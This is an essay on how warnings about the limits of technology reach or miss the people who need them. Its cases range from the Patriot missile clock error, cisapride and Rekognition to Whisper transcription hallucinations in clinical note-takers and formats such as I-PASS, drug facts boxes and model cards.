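After the radar first detects a missile, the Patriot's computer predicts where the missile will be next and searches only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the computer's clock, which counts tenths of a second from the moment someone switches the system on. The computer lost a little precision each time it converted this count for its calculations, and the error grew by about 0.0034 seconds for every hour of running. GAO's figures for the shift in metres imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second:

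| Hours since last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The system lost its target once the shift reached 50%, which took about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

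The Army already had enough information to put the 20 hours in its message. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Because the error grows steadily, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours (8 × 50/20 = 20). Officials used the data to correct the software but did not do this calculation. They assumed that other crews weren't running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. The assumption had some basis, since the Patriot's designers expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, though, batteries guarded fixed positions such as airfields.

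The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day too late. Restarting the system was a much simpler remedy that was already available. It took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have meant 12 restarts in 100 hours, or at most 18 minutes out of action, though it would not have guaranteed an interception. GAO does not establish whether the crew read the message, but a crew that did had no way of knowing that 100 hours was five times too long.

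### A precise warning that doctors did not follow

Cisapride, a heartburn drug sold in the United States as Propulsid, could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances in patients who took certain other medicines or had certain illnesses. In June 1998 the FDA ruled that these patients should not take it. The label carried a stronger boxed warning, and doctors received a letter about the change. Unlike the Patriot message, this warning specified which cases it covered and what to do about them.

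Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, compared prescribing at three sites in the year before the FDA's action and the year after it. They measured the share of cisapride users who, according to the label, should not have been taking it:

| Site | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | 24% |
| B | 30% | 28% |
| C | 60% | 58% |

The share fell by only two percentage points at each site, which shows that most of the doctors who kept prescribing cisapride were no more selective about who got it. The total number of people taking the drug may also have changed, so these figures alone cannot show how many patients the warning protected.

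The warning had identified the right patients. PharmExec, a trade magazine, describes an analysis of 270 reports of harm, including 70 deaths, in which about 85% of the cases involved people with known risks. At site B, 28% of users were at risk. If the same share applied to the users behind these reports, a user at risk was about 15 times as likely to appear in a report as any other user. The shares at the other two sites give ratios of 4 and 18. These estimates are rough because the reports did not come from the three sites and the two sources may define risk differently.

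In early 2000 the FDA tried again, telling doctors to use cisapride only as a last resort and to check the patient's heart with an electrocardiogram first (Gottlieb, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*, 2000). In March the manufacturer, Janssen, announced that it would stop marketing the drug in the United States on 14 July. By the end of 1999 there had been 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms, 80 of them fatal (Pharmaceutical Online, *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride*, 2000). Patients for whom nothing else worked could still get cisapride through a special programme, but only if they met set criteria.

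Timing is one likely reason doctors changed their prescribing so little, though Smalley and colleagues' figures cannot show why. A doctor might read the letter, then months later see a patient with heartburn and have to remember which drugs should not be taken with cisapride. Another doctor may also have prescribed one of those drugs without mentioning it.

### Why more alerts can mean less attention

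Prescribing software can solve the timing problem by showing an alert as the doctor orders the drug, but doctors dismiss most of these alerts. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

Doctors are often right to override an alert. The patient may have taken the combination safely for years, or the doctor may already be monitoring the risk. But doctors may stop reading the alerts, just as people may stop reading routine disclaimers in chatbot answers.

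Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a visit. Suppose a doctor accepts half of all reminders when there is only one per visit, and each extra one cuts that rate by 30%. The average number accepted per visit then rises from 0.50 with one reminder to 0.70 with two and 0.74 with three, but each reminder after that lowers it, to 0.69 with four and 0.60 with five. The reminders may not be the whole cause of the drop in acceptance, because patients with complicated illnesses trigger more reminders and also leave the doctor less time for each.

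The calculation still gives suppliers a reason to be selective about which warnings they add. Adding one after every incident may protect the company in court, but it can make older warnings less effective, including those about more serious dangers.

### Amazon's two thresholds

A supplier can also recommend one setting and ship another as the default. Amazon's Rekognition software compares faces and gives each possible match a similarity score. Customers choose a threshold, and the software returns only matches that score above it. The default threshold was 80%.

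In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition's default confidence threshold of 80% to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members, or about 5%. Amazon objected that 80% was unsuitable for police work, for which it recommended at least 95%. It soon raised its recommendation to 99% and said it had found no false matches at that setting in its own test.

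The ACLU's result does not show how Rekognition performs at a 99% threshold, but a police department that never changed the setting would have been using the ACLU's threshold, not Amazon's. In January 2019 the news site Gizmodo reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the software's best-known police users, did not use a threshold, so its officers saw the closest matches however low they scored.

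An officer could also mistake a score of 80% for an 80% chance that two faces belong to the same person. The score is only the software's estimate of how similar the faces are. The chance that they belong to the same person also depends on how many faces the software has searched and whether the right person is among them. Amazon stopped offering Rekognition's face matching to the police in 2020, at first for one year and then indefinitely, but other companies still supply similar software.

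### Police who treated a match as proof

St. Louis tells its officers in writing that face recognition results are "nonscientific" and should never be the only basis for a decision. The software's manual also asks for a high-quality image. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a case in which these warnings made little difference. A transit detective was looking for two men who had beaten a security guard on a train platform. He uploaded a blurry picture of one attacker, who wore a hood and a surgical mask, and the software suggested Christopher Gatlin, among others. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release, and needed more than two years to clear his name.

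The system searched more than 250,000 arrest photographs. If one stranger in 10,000 looks enough like a half-hidden face to be a plausible candidate, a search of that size will find about 25 such people. The real attacker may not be in the database.

The detectives did look for a second piece of evidence. They showed six photographs to the guard, who remembered almost nothing about the attack because of a brain injury. At first he put Gatlin's picture in the discard pile and pointed to another man. An officer then urged him to imagine the men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. A judge later threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

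Even a fair line-up would have been weak support. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the newspaper that the software may pick someone who looks so much like the culprit that a witness will naturally choose the same person. The witness then repeats the software's mistake, but the police appear to have two pieces of evidence. A general instruction to corroborate a match therefore leaves out much of the fourth part of a warning, the action. Officers need to know what counts as independent evidence, such as fingerprints, phone location records or a checked alibi.

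The Washington Post found sufficiently detailed records at 23 police departments and concluded that 15 of them (65%) had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the department's own rules. The 23 departments are not a random sample, since many others kept poor records or did not share them, so the national share could be higher or lower. Fortune (2025) reports that in the eight wrongful arrests known at the time, police had not checked the suspect's alibi in six cases and had not collected important evidence in five.

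Better detective work would probably have prevented most of these arrests, and Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* blames police practice rather than the software. A Kentucky prosecutor told The Washington Post that officers must be free to use common sense. But officers had no good information about how often a match is wrong. The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, and nobody has independently tested it on the blurry images that police often use. At least one police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Seven of the eight people arrested were Black, and federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men.

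Detroit strengthened its rule in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, another man wrongfully arrested after a match. The city agreed that officers must collect independent evidence before they ask for an arrest warrant. The problem has continued elsewhere. The ACLU of Georgia later described a new case and counted at least 13 earlier ones, although some of the increase may come from lawyers and reporters looking harder.

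### Whisper in the consulting room

Whisper is a speech-to-text model that OpenAI lets anyone download. In the model card, OpenAI recommends against using it in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and acknowledges that it can produce text nobody spoke. The card gives no rate for this error. It also does not mention medicine, so a hospital could reasonably wonder whether writing up an appointment counts as decision-making.

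*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a study by outside researchers, provides the missing figure for how often Whisper invents text. The researchers used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short interview recordings in spring 2023 and found invented text in 187 of them (1.4%). About 38% of the inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence or made-up relationships. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, compared with 1.2% for other speakers. Longer pauses seemed to be one cause.

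The recordings lasted about ten seconds on average, which makes 1.4% a larger number than it sounds. A 15-minute appointment contains 90 such stretches. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of an invention, about 72% of appointments would contain at least one:

chance of at least one invention = 1 − (1 − 0.014)⁹⁰ ≈ 72%

The true figure for medical appointments could be quite different, because Whisper probably invents text more often with certain speakers and around silences. Whisper also improved. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through it again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text.

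*OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, Associated Press, October 2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a note-taking tool that Nabla had built on Whisper. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million appointments. The tool erased the original audio, so a doctor who doubted a sentence could not check it against the recording. Schellmann was also one of the researchers behind *Careless Whisper*, so the article and the study are not fully independent.

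Nabla (2024) replied that it had trained its own model from Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical recordings, partly to suppress invented text. Its software also splits each note into facts and checks them against the transcript, and the doctor reviews the note soon after the appointment. The company argued that keeping every recording would create more privacy problems than it solved, and said that doctors could save the audio if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed.

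These are real safeguards, but the automatic check compares the note only with the transcript, not with the audio. If the speech model invents a drug, the drug appears in the transcript and the note passes. The doctor's memory is then the main protection. In a second post two days later, Nabla (2024) reported that its model had invented nothing on the 187 recordings where Whisper had invented text. That is good evidence that Nabla had fixed those failures. It is weaker evidence about new ones, because the recordings total only about half an hour of interviews and include no medical appointments.

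An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox that the company already prohibits certain high-stakes uses for customers who run Whisper through its paid service, and recommends against high-risk uses of the downloadable version (*OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*). Whether customers face a ban or only advice about the same danger therefore depends on how they get the model. The version on Hugging Face has an Apache 2.0 licence, so a company that downloads it can ignore the advice without breaking the licence.

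Some customers see an even weaker warning. Microsoft offers Whisper through its cloud service, and the ChatGPT-written summary on its *openai-whisper-large* page advises using the model "with caution" in high-risk domains, whereas OpenAI had recommended against such use altogether. The summary also mentions that the model can repeat text but omits its most dangerous fault, which is that it can invent text. Microsoft tells readers to consult the original card, but a programmer in a hurry could easily choose the model without learning about this fault.

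Whisper still produces text when no one is speaking. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, tested a large version on recordings that contained no speech, and the model produced text for 87% of them. Their correction reduced the rate to 27%. These rates cannot be compared with the 1.4%, which came from recordings of people talking. The fault may also spread, because developers train other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out.

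The advice to check each note now applies to many products, whether or not they use Whisper. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports on a May 2026 finding by Ontario's auditor general that AI note-takers recommended by the province had regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information in tests with two simulated appointments. An organisation that supports the province's doctors had advised them to review every note. But according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*, none of the approved products required a doctor to confirm that a note was accurate. Requiring confirmation might help, although doctors could learn to click through it as they do with drug alerts.

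Doctors seem to vary widely in how carefully they review AI-written notes. In a trial of one AI note-taker, Taylor et al. (2026) found that individual doctors changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, and that 143 of 960 notes (15%) went into the record unedited. Doctors may have read these notes and found nothing to change, since most notes were good. The researchers checked 356 notes for errors and found a significant one in 19 (5.3%). If doctors had left notes with significant errors unedited as often as other notes, about eight in every thousand notes would have gone into the record unedited with a significant error.

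### The buyer reads and someone else uses

In the AI cases, the people most likely to read the warning were not the people who needed it:

| Product | Most likely to read the warning | Needed it in daily work |
|---|---|---|
| Rekognition | Programmers who set up the software | Officers looking at a list of faces |
| The St. Louis face search | Officials who wrote the policy and the manual | A detective with an unsolved assault |
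| Whisper | Engineers choosing a speech model | A doctor approving a finished note |

A hospital's purchasing staff might study a supplier's documents for weeks before signing a contract, but a busy doctor first sees the product as a tidy note to approve. Unless somebody at the hospital rewrites the warning for doctors, it stays with the contract. When one company builds on another's model, the warning also has to pass through an extra company. A hospital that buys Nabla's product, which is built on an OpenAI model, receives Nabla's documents and may never look for OpenAI's.

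Cisapride fits this explanation less well, because the letters went to the profession that wrote the prescriptions. The burden of following the label may explain more of that case, since by 2000 it meant an electrocardiogram and blood tests before a patient could start a heartburn drug. Similarly, a detective who corroborates a match has to do much of the work that the software seemed to save.

Note-taking software has the same problem. Suppose a doctor needs eight minutes to write a note, three minutes to check an AI draft properly and half a minute to skim it. With 20 patients a day, careful checking saves 100 minutes and skimming saves 150. The doctor gains the extra 50 minutes from skimming, while any harm falls on a patient, perhaps months later. If the hospital bought the software to fit in more appointments and planned its schedule around the 150 minutes, even a doctor who has read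 the warning will not have time to follow it.

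## Documents designed to keep warnings intact for several readers

It is hard to compare how well formats protect a warning because researchers have measured different things. Some tested whether readers understood or remembered a warning, others asked what readers would choose, and a few counted injuries. A format can help readers understand a warning without preventing any injuries.

### The I-PASS handover

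At the end of a shift, a hospital doctor hands over patients to a colleague who may never have met them. I-PASS is a routine for this conversation and for the written notes that go with it. It has five elements:

| Element | What happens | Closest part of an AI warning |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | The outgoing doctor states how sick the patient is | Size |
| Patient summary | The doctor explains why the patient came in, what has happened since and the current plan | The failure and its background |
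| Action list | The doctor lists the tasks for the next shift, or states that there are none | Action |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | The doctor describes what might go wrong and what to do if it does | Condition and action |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points aloud and asks questions | None |

The last element lets the doctors catch a mistake while both are still in the room. If the outgoing doctor says to call intensive care if a child's oxygen level falls below 90%, and the incoming doctor repeats the figure as 80%, the outgoing doctor can correct it. According to HealthDay's *Better Physician Communication at Shift Change Reduces Errors*, the receiver's questions also help show that the message was clear.

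In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the routine, then counted again during the same months of the following year. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
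|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable injuries from medical care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Injuries from care that involved no error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23%, and preventable injuries fell by 30%, or about one fewer injury for every 70 admissions. The change in the last row could easily be due to chance. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study measured harm directly, which is rare, but it had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old routine, so some other improvement during those two years could have contributed. The hospitals started at different times, which makes a single outside cause less likely, and the steady rate of unavoidable injuries suggests that patients had not become healthier. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the routine was in use. The two doctors who classified each incident did not know, but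 they could judge only the incidents the nurses had found.

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, although that rise could be due to chance. The hospital with the largest fall went from 54.0 to 29.8, and without it the overall reduction would still have been about 17%.

I-PASS came with a two-hour workshop, role-play, feedback from senior doctors and a poster campaign, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the five elements. Medication errors fell only from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions, which could be chance. A company that hopes a similar routine will prevent dosing errors should be cautious about the 23% figure.

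A later project in orthopaedic surgery is another reason for caution. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 70% of the staff who answered a survey thought communication and safety had improved, but rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not change significantly across about 2,000 patients. Those outcomes have many causes besides poor handovers, so the routine may still have prevented smaller errors that the project didn't count.

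An AI company could use the receiver's summary in its release meetings by having the product manager repeat each serious limitation back to the evaluator who found it. A supplier can check understanding the same way when it trains a hospital's staff, but not when people only read its published model card.

### Drug facts boxes

Schwartz and Woloshin, the doctors who criticised American drug labels for leaving out what reviewers knew, also designed a replacement, the drug facts box. It is a one-page table of what happened to people who took a drug and people who did not. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives the example of Abilify, which doctors can add to an antidepressant that has not worked well enough. In six-week trials, 11 more patients in every 100 responded well on Abilify than on a placebo, and 21 more developed akathisia, a severe restlessness. An advertisement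 for the drug had listed akathisia among milder effects such as headache and nausea, and given no figures for how well the drug worked.

With their colleague Gilbert Welch, they published two randomised trials of the box in 2009. In the first, 231 adults saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one clearly better. Half of the advertisements came with facts boxes and half with the usual small print. With the boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% without them. The second trial used drugs for preventing heart disease and had 219 participants, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website. Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 72% of those with boxes correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack. In the other group, 9% did, and 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

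These are large differences, but the control group had to judge the drugs without the figures in the boxes. The trials are therefore good evidence for giving people numbers but weaker evidence for putting them in a table. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, tested the effect of format by giving 2,305 people in Britain the same facts about a flu vaccine or antibiotics, either as a table or as prose. Table readers understood more. A randomly chosen table reader would score higher than a randomly chosen prose reader about 61% of the time. Table readers also remembered slightly more after six weeks, when the equivalent figure was about 53%.

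The table did not change which treatment people said they would recommend, but this isn't necessarily a failure, since neither treatment was clearly the right choice. Tables also don't always help understanding. The review *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information* includes two experiments on cancer prognosis in which readers of tables and prose did about equally well.

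The most useful experiment for AI warnings may be a national trial by Schwartz and Woloshin that tested how to explain uncertainty. Some of its 2,944 participants read a short explanation of why new drugs carry unknown risks. Of those who read it, 53% chose an older drug over an equally effective new one, compared with 34% of those who didn't. A model card could likewise explain why a small test leaves a failure rate uncertain, so that readers know how to interpret the uncertainty.

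All the choices in these trials were hypothetical. Schwartz and Woloshin also had a financial interest, as founders and shareholders of the company Informulary. Despite good trial results, the box did not get onto drug packaging. The FDA's advisers had supported it, and Congress had told the agency to consider it, but the agency said it needed another three to five years to study the evidence.

### Fixed sentences on chemical labels

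Chemical labels prevent rewording by using standard statements. Under the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System (GHS), a chemical's danger determines its hazard statement. A substance that is poisonous to swallow gets "Fatal if swallowed", "Toxic if swallowed" or "Harmful if swallowed", depending on how much of it is deadly. *Children and Parents' Awareness Regarding Potential Hazards* describes the label's other parts, which include precautionary statements and pictograms. Each hazard statement has a code, so a translator can look up the official wording.

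A sales department cannot change "fatal" to "harmful" in a chemical's hazard statement. No such restriction stopped General Motors from removing "stall" from its bulletin. But a hazard statement describes how dangerous the chemical is, not how likely an accident is in a particular workshop, so it conveys only part of the risk.

Many users don't understand chemical hazard labels. In *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall*, Sathar, Dalvie and Rother (2016) found generally low understanding and recall among workers and consumers. In one Malaysian study, 99% of industrial workers understood the flame symbol, but only 27% understood the one for compressed gas. *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* describes a 2022 test of 68 hospital cleaners in Tehran. Only two of 11 signs met a US standard for comprehension, and 25% of the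 cleaners understood the sign for skin irritants, which they probably handle often.

These studies mostly tested symbols, so we can't tell from them how well people understand the sentences. Symbols may still help people who can read, since readers in one experiment answered questions about safety sheets faster when the sheets included pictograms. Training also helps, but perhaps not enough. In one American study, 88% of younger adults' answers were correct after training, but the figure was 43% in a later study by the same researcher.

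AI developers could adopt fixed sentences for common failures, such as "This model may invent speech during silence," which every company that built on the model would have to repeat word for word. Developers would first need to agree on the types of failure and on the tests that determine which sentence applies. Deployers would still have to teach their staff what the sentences mean.

### Experimental formats for AI

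Standard model cards can be hard to follow even for people who work with AI models. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed several versions of a card to ten experts. All ten doubted that an analyst without machine learning training would understand a standard card or know how to act on it. The interactive version described a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, and it let readers enter their own sentences, upload data and see how the model performed on particular groups. Crisan and colleagues then interviewed analysts without machine learning training, bringing the total to 30 participants.

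The interviews are good evidence of what confused people, but they don't establish whether an interactive card would stop someone from misusing a model. Trying out a model can give false reassurance. If a model fails on 2% of inputs, a reader who tries ten has an 82% chance of seeing no failure. One expert wanted the interactive parts to look different from the standard ones, which would also help readers tell their own few trials apart from the developer's measurements.

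Winecoff and Bogen describe an experiment by Boyd (2021) that tested more directly whether datasheets help people notice problems. Participants who had a datasheet were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting, though those without one often recognised similar concerns once the researcher asked. Both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a concrete plan, so the datasheet seems to have helped people recognise a problem more than decide what to do about it.

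A newer project, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), tries to restore the context of test scores that are reported without their test conditions. Its database links about 102,000 results for 5,816 models to the exact test behind each score. For example, it traces GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" to the advanced section of a shorter test called MATH-500, as run by Artificial Analysis, and shows which settings are missing. The same records appear in one view for researchers and another for policy readers.

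In the database, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and test, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half of cases. These figures describe the public record, and some of the missing settings may exist in documents that the database doesn't cover. Reuel and colleagues interviewed potential users while developing the cards, but the audit doesn't measure whether the cards help policy readers make better decisions.

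Komarla and Szymanski (2026), in *MERCI Cards*, address the decision to release an AI system, using examples from criminal justice. A team scores the system's output on several qualities, and the system passes only if:

average score ≥ overall threshold, and each score ≥ its own minimum

Suppose a tool that summarises court records scores 0.95 for grammar, 0.95 for layout, 0.90 for completeness and 0.50 for quoting the record correctly. Its average of about 0.83 would pass an overall threshold of 0.80, but a separate minimum of 0.80 for quotation would stop the release. The team chooses the minimum and can set it at zero, but must record its choice so that later readers can see who accepted the risk. The card also records where an AI judge and human reviewers disagree, which helps the team decide what people still need to check.

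The rule could prevent the kind of averaging that hid the error rate for young children in the medical chatbot example. But the full method uses several dozen mathematical symbols, so a public defender deciding whether to trust a quotation would need a separate plain-language version.

The evidence for these formats is uneven:

| Format | What the studies measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| I-PASS | Errors and harm | The same hospitals before the routine |
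| Drug facts boxes | Understanding, recall and hypothetical choices | Randomly assigned groups |
| Chemical labels | Understanding and recall | Usually none |
| Interactive model cards | Readers' reactions | Standard cards |
| Datasheets | Whether people noticed ethical problems | People without the document |
| Evaluation Cards | Gaps in published results | Reports by developers and outsiders |
| MERCI Cards | Quality of an AI system's output | Earlier versions of the system |

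None of the four AI projects counted injuries to the people a system affects or wrongful decisions about them. A hospital could start by randomly assigning wards different versions of a warning, then counting how many invented drugs or wrong doses the staff catch.

### What lawyers and campaigners want to know

People outside AI companies often want information that a better layout would not supply. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people who worked on AI law or for civil-society organisations. The participants explained their reactions as they read real documents, including model cards and Microsoft's Transparency Notes.

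Many participants thought the documents could be valuable but served companies' needs before those of the people affected. One researcher pointed out that accuracy figures don't address the harm of surveillance, since "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." Participants wanted to know how people would use a model, who had defined the problem it was meant to solve, and what policy choices lay behind technical decisions.

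They also worried that companies would publish polished documents for harmless models and none for risky ones. One participant thought legal departments had reason to prevent disclosure because admitting knowledge of a harm could make the company liable. Others objected to documents that listed serious limitations while the company kept selling the product, or that made users responsible for avoiding the harm. These readers could see even a complete warning as a poor substitute for fixing or withdrawing the product.

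The sample was small and mostly American, and the interviews date from 2023. Some people refused to take part because the researchers worked for a technology company, so the study may understate how critical such readers are. Their concerns still matter for design. A company can add a plain-language summary fairly cheaply, but it may resist publishing the information that an outside critic needs most.

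### One document or several?

A company with one document avoids publishing two versions that contradict each other. Staff also know where to look, instead of searching through project descriptions, internal wikis and slide decks. Winecoff and Bogen add that a single document is easier to keep up to date, and that a team with little time may do better to write one good document than several rushed ones.

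Readers need different things from AI documentation. When one team designed documentation for healthcare data, machine-learning experts cared most about what the dataset contained, while medical experts focused on diagnoses and how the data had been collected. Readers can also act only within their own jobs. A compliance officer can forbid a use but can't change the code, so an instruction to adjust the model's settings doesn't help them. Winecoff and Bogen cite a study in which many non-technical readers couldn't identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation.

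Separate documents solve this problem, but they become inconsistent over time. Suppose a company describes a failure in five documents, then discovers that it is twice as common as they say. If each document's owner has a 90% chance of making the correction, there is only a 59% chance that all five will be corrected (0.9 to the power of 5). A hospital that finds different figures in the sales brochure and the manual might then have no way to tell which is current.

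A layered document is a reasonable compromise. The company keeps one full record of each limitation, and writers draw short versions from it for particular readers. Each short version includes the record's date and a link to the record. When an evaluator changes the record, the company's software can notify everyone responsible for a short version. Software can also read the record if each part of the warning has its own field. Schwartz and Woloshin proposed something similar for drugs, with a simple box for patients and a more detailed one for doctors, both based on the FDA's reviews.

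A shared record spreads mistakes as well as corrections, so someone who knows the test has to check it. The people writing the short versions can still cut the wrong detail. The company could reduce that risk by letting them simplify the explanation but requiring the evaluator's agreement before they remove the condition or the action. Expandable sections and other interactive features can put every layer in one place, but Winecoff and Bogen warn that these take engineering time and can overwhelm readers if badly organised.

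### Official forms for different readers

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that marks which items are for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. For example, regulators can ask how much energy the training used, while downstream developers learn how to build the model into a product.

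The form helps companies meet the AI Act's requirement that developers of general-purpose models give downstream developers enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. But the Act's list of minimum contents has no separate entry for error rates or known failures. A company could complete every item on the list without mentioning a dosing error, although it might then breach the broader requirement.

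The Act sets further requirements for high-risk systems. The supplier's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could endanger people, and the human oversight it needs. Deployers must follow those instructions and monitor the system. Together, these duties cover all four parts of a warning and make someone responsible for acting on it.

A US health department rule requires companies that supply predictive tools with certified health-record software to show users 31 "source attributes". These include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, known limitations and measures of performance. A doctor can look them up in the software, which is closer to the moment of use than a contract or a system card.

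Both governments have since moved to delay or remove some of these duties:

| Rule | Original start | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for those already on the market | Commission enforcement due from August 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | August 2026 for most, August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices | In November 2025 the Commission proposed delays to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 |
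| US source attributes | January 2025 | In December 2025 the health department proposed removing them |

To take effect, the EU delay needed the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments, and the American repeal needed a final rule. Anyone relying on these duties in December 2026 should therefore check the text in force. A hospital can avoid some of the uncertainty by writing the same requirements into its contract with the supplier.

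### Rewriting a vague limitation

Whisper, the speech-to-text model, is a good test of these ideas because outside researchers have measured its best-known failure. A typical vague warning would be "Transcripts may contain inaccuracies." A hospital could replace it with a warning based on the *Careless Whisper* study:

| Part | Rewritten warning |
|---|---|
| Condition | When Whisper transcribes speech, especially with long pauses, |
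| Failure | it may add words that nobody spoke. |
| Size | In a spring 2023 test, this happened in 187 of 13,140 short interview clips (1.4%), and about 38% of the additions were potentially harmful. The test did not include medical appointments. |
| Action | Before approving a note, compare every drug, dose and diagnosis with the recording. |

The date matters because Whisper had improved by the end of that year. Engineers choosing a speech model need the full version and a link to the study, so they can repeat the test on their own recordings. A doctor approving notes could see a shorter version: "This transcript may include words nobody said, especially after a pause. In one test, this happened in about one in 70 ten-second clips. Check drugs, doses and diagnoses against the recording."

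The short version keeps all four parts in fewer than 40 words. But a doctor can follow its advice only if the recording still exists, and in 2024 Nabla's note-taking tool erased the audio. A hospital using a tool like that would have to change how it stores recordings before giving its doctors this warning.

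## Limits built into the product or its interface

A written warning works only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by building the limit into the product. The product might start with a safe setting, reject an input it cannot handle, or wait for a person's confirmation. The loss of a European rocket in 1996 began a long argument about how much such limits help.

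### What the Ariane 5 engineers knew

Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software reused from an earlier rocket, Ariane 4.

The software ran in a guidance unit that measured the rocket's movements. One of its functions aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose in flight, but kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let teams restart an interrupted countdown without a 45-minute realignment, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the programme kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

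The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed within the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large. The conversion failed in both guidance units, which ran identical software. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit shut down a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then treated the active unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

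People in the programme had most of the information they needed to prevent this, but it was in different places:

| Information | Where it was | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seven variables could cause this kind of error, and engineers had protected four | The protection was in the code | Nothing in the code explained why the other three had none |
| Why the other three seemed safe | Other project documents | The amount of paperwork hid the reasoning from outside reviewers |
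| The limit this created for the guidance unit | Missing from the unit's specification | Nobody compared it with Ariane 5's flight path |
| Ariane 5's flight path | Simulations of the whole rocket | Those simulations used a software substitute for the guidance unit |

The engineers left three variables unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They thought these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The companies involved made this decision together. They also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit against it.

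The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no deliberate concealment. It recommended that the specification of every mission-critical device include the restrictions on its use, and that engineers give the documents justifying a design the same attention as the code.

### Should the limit have been in the code?

A written restriction would still have needed a reader. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, proposed putting the limit in the software as a condition that a computer can check:

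horizontal bias ≤ maximum bias

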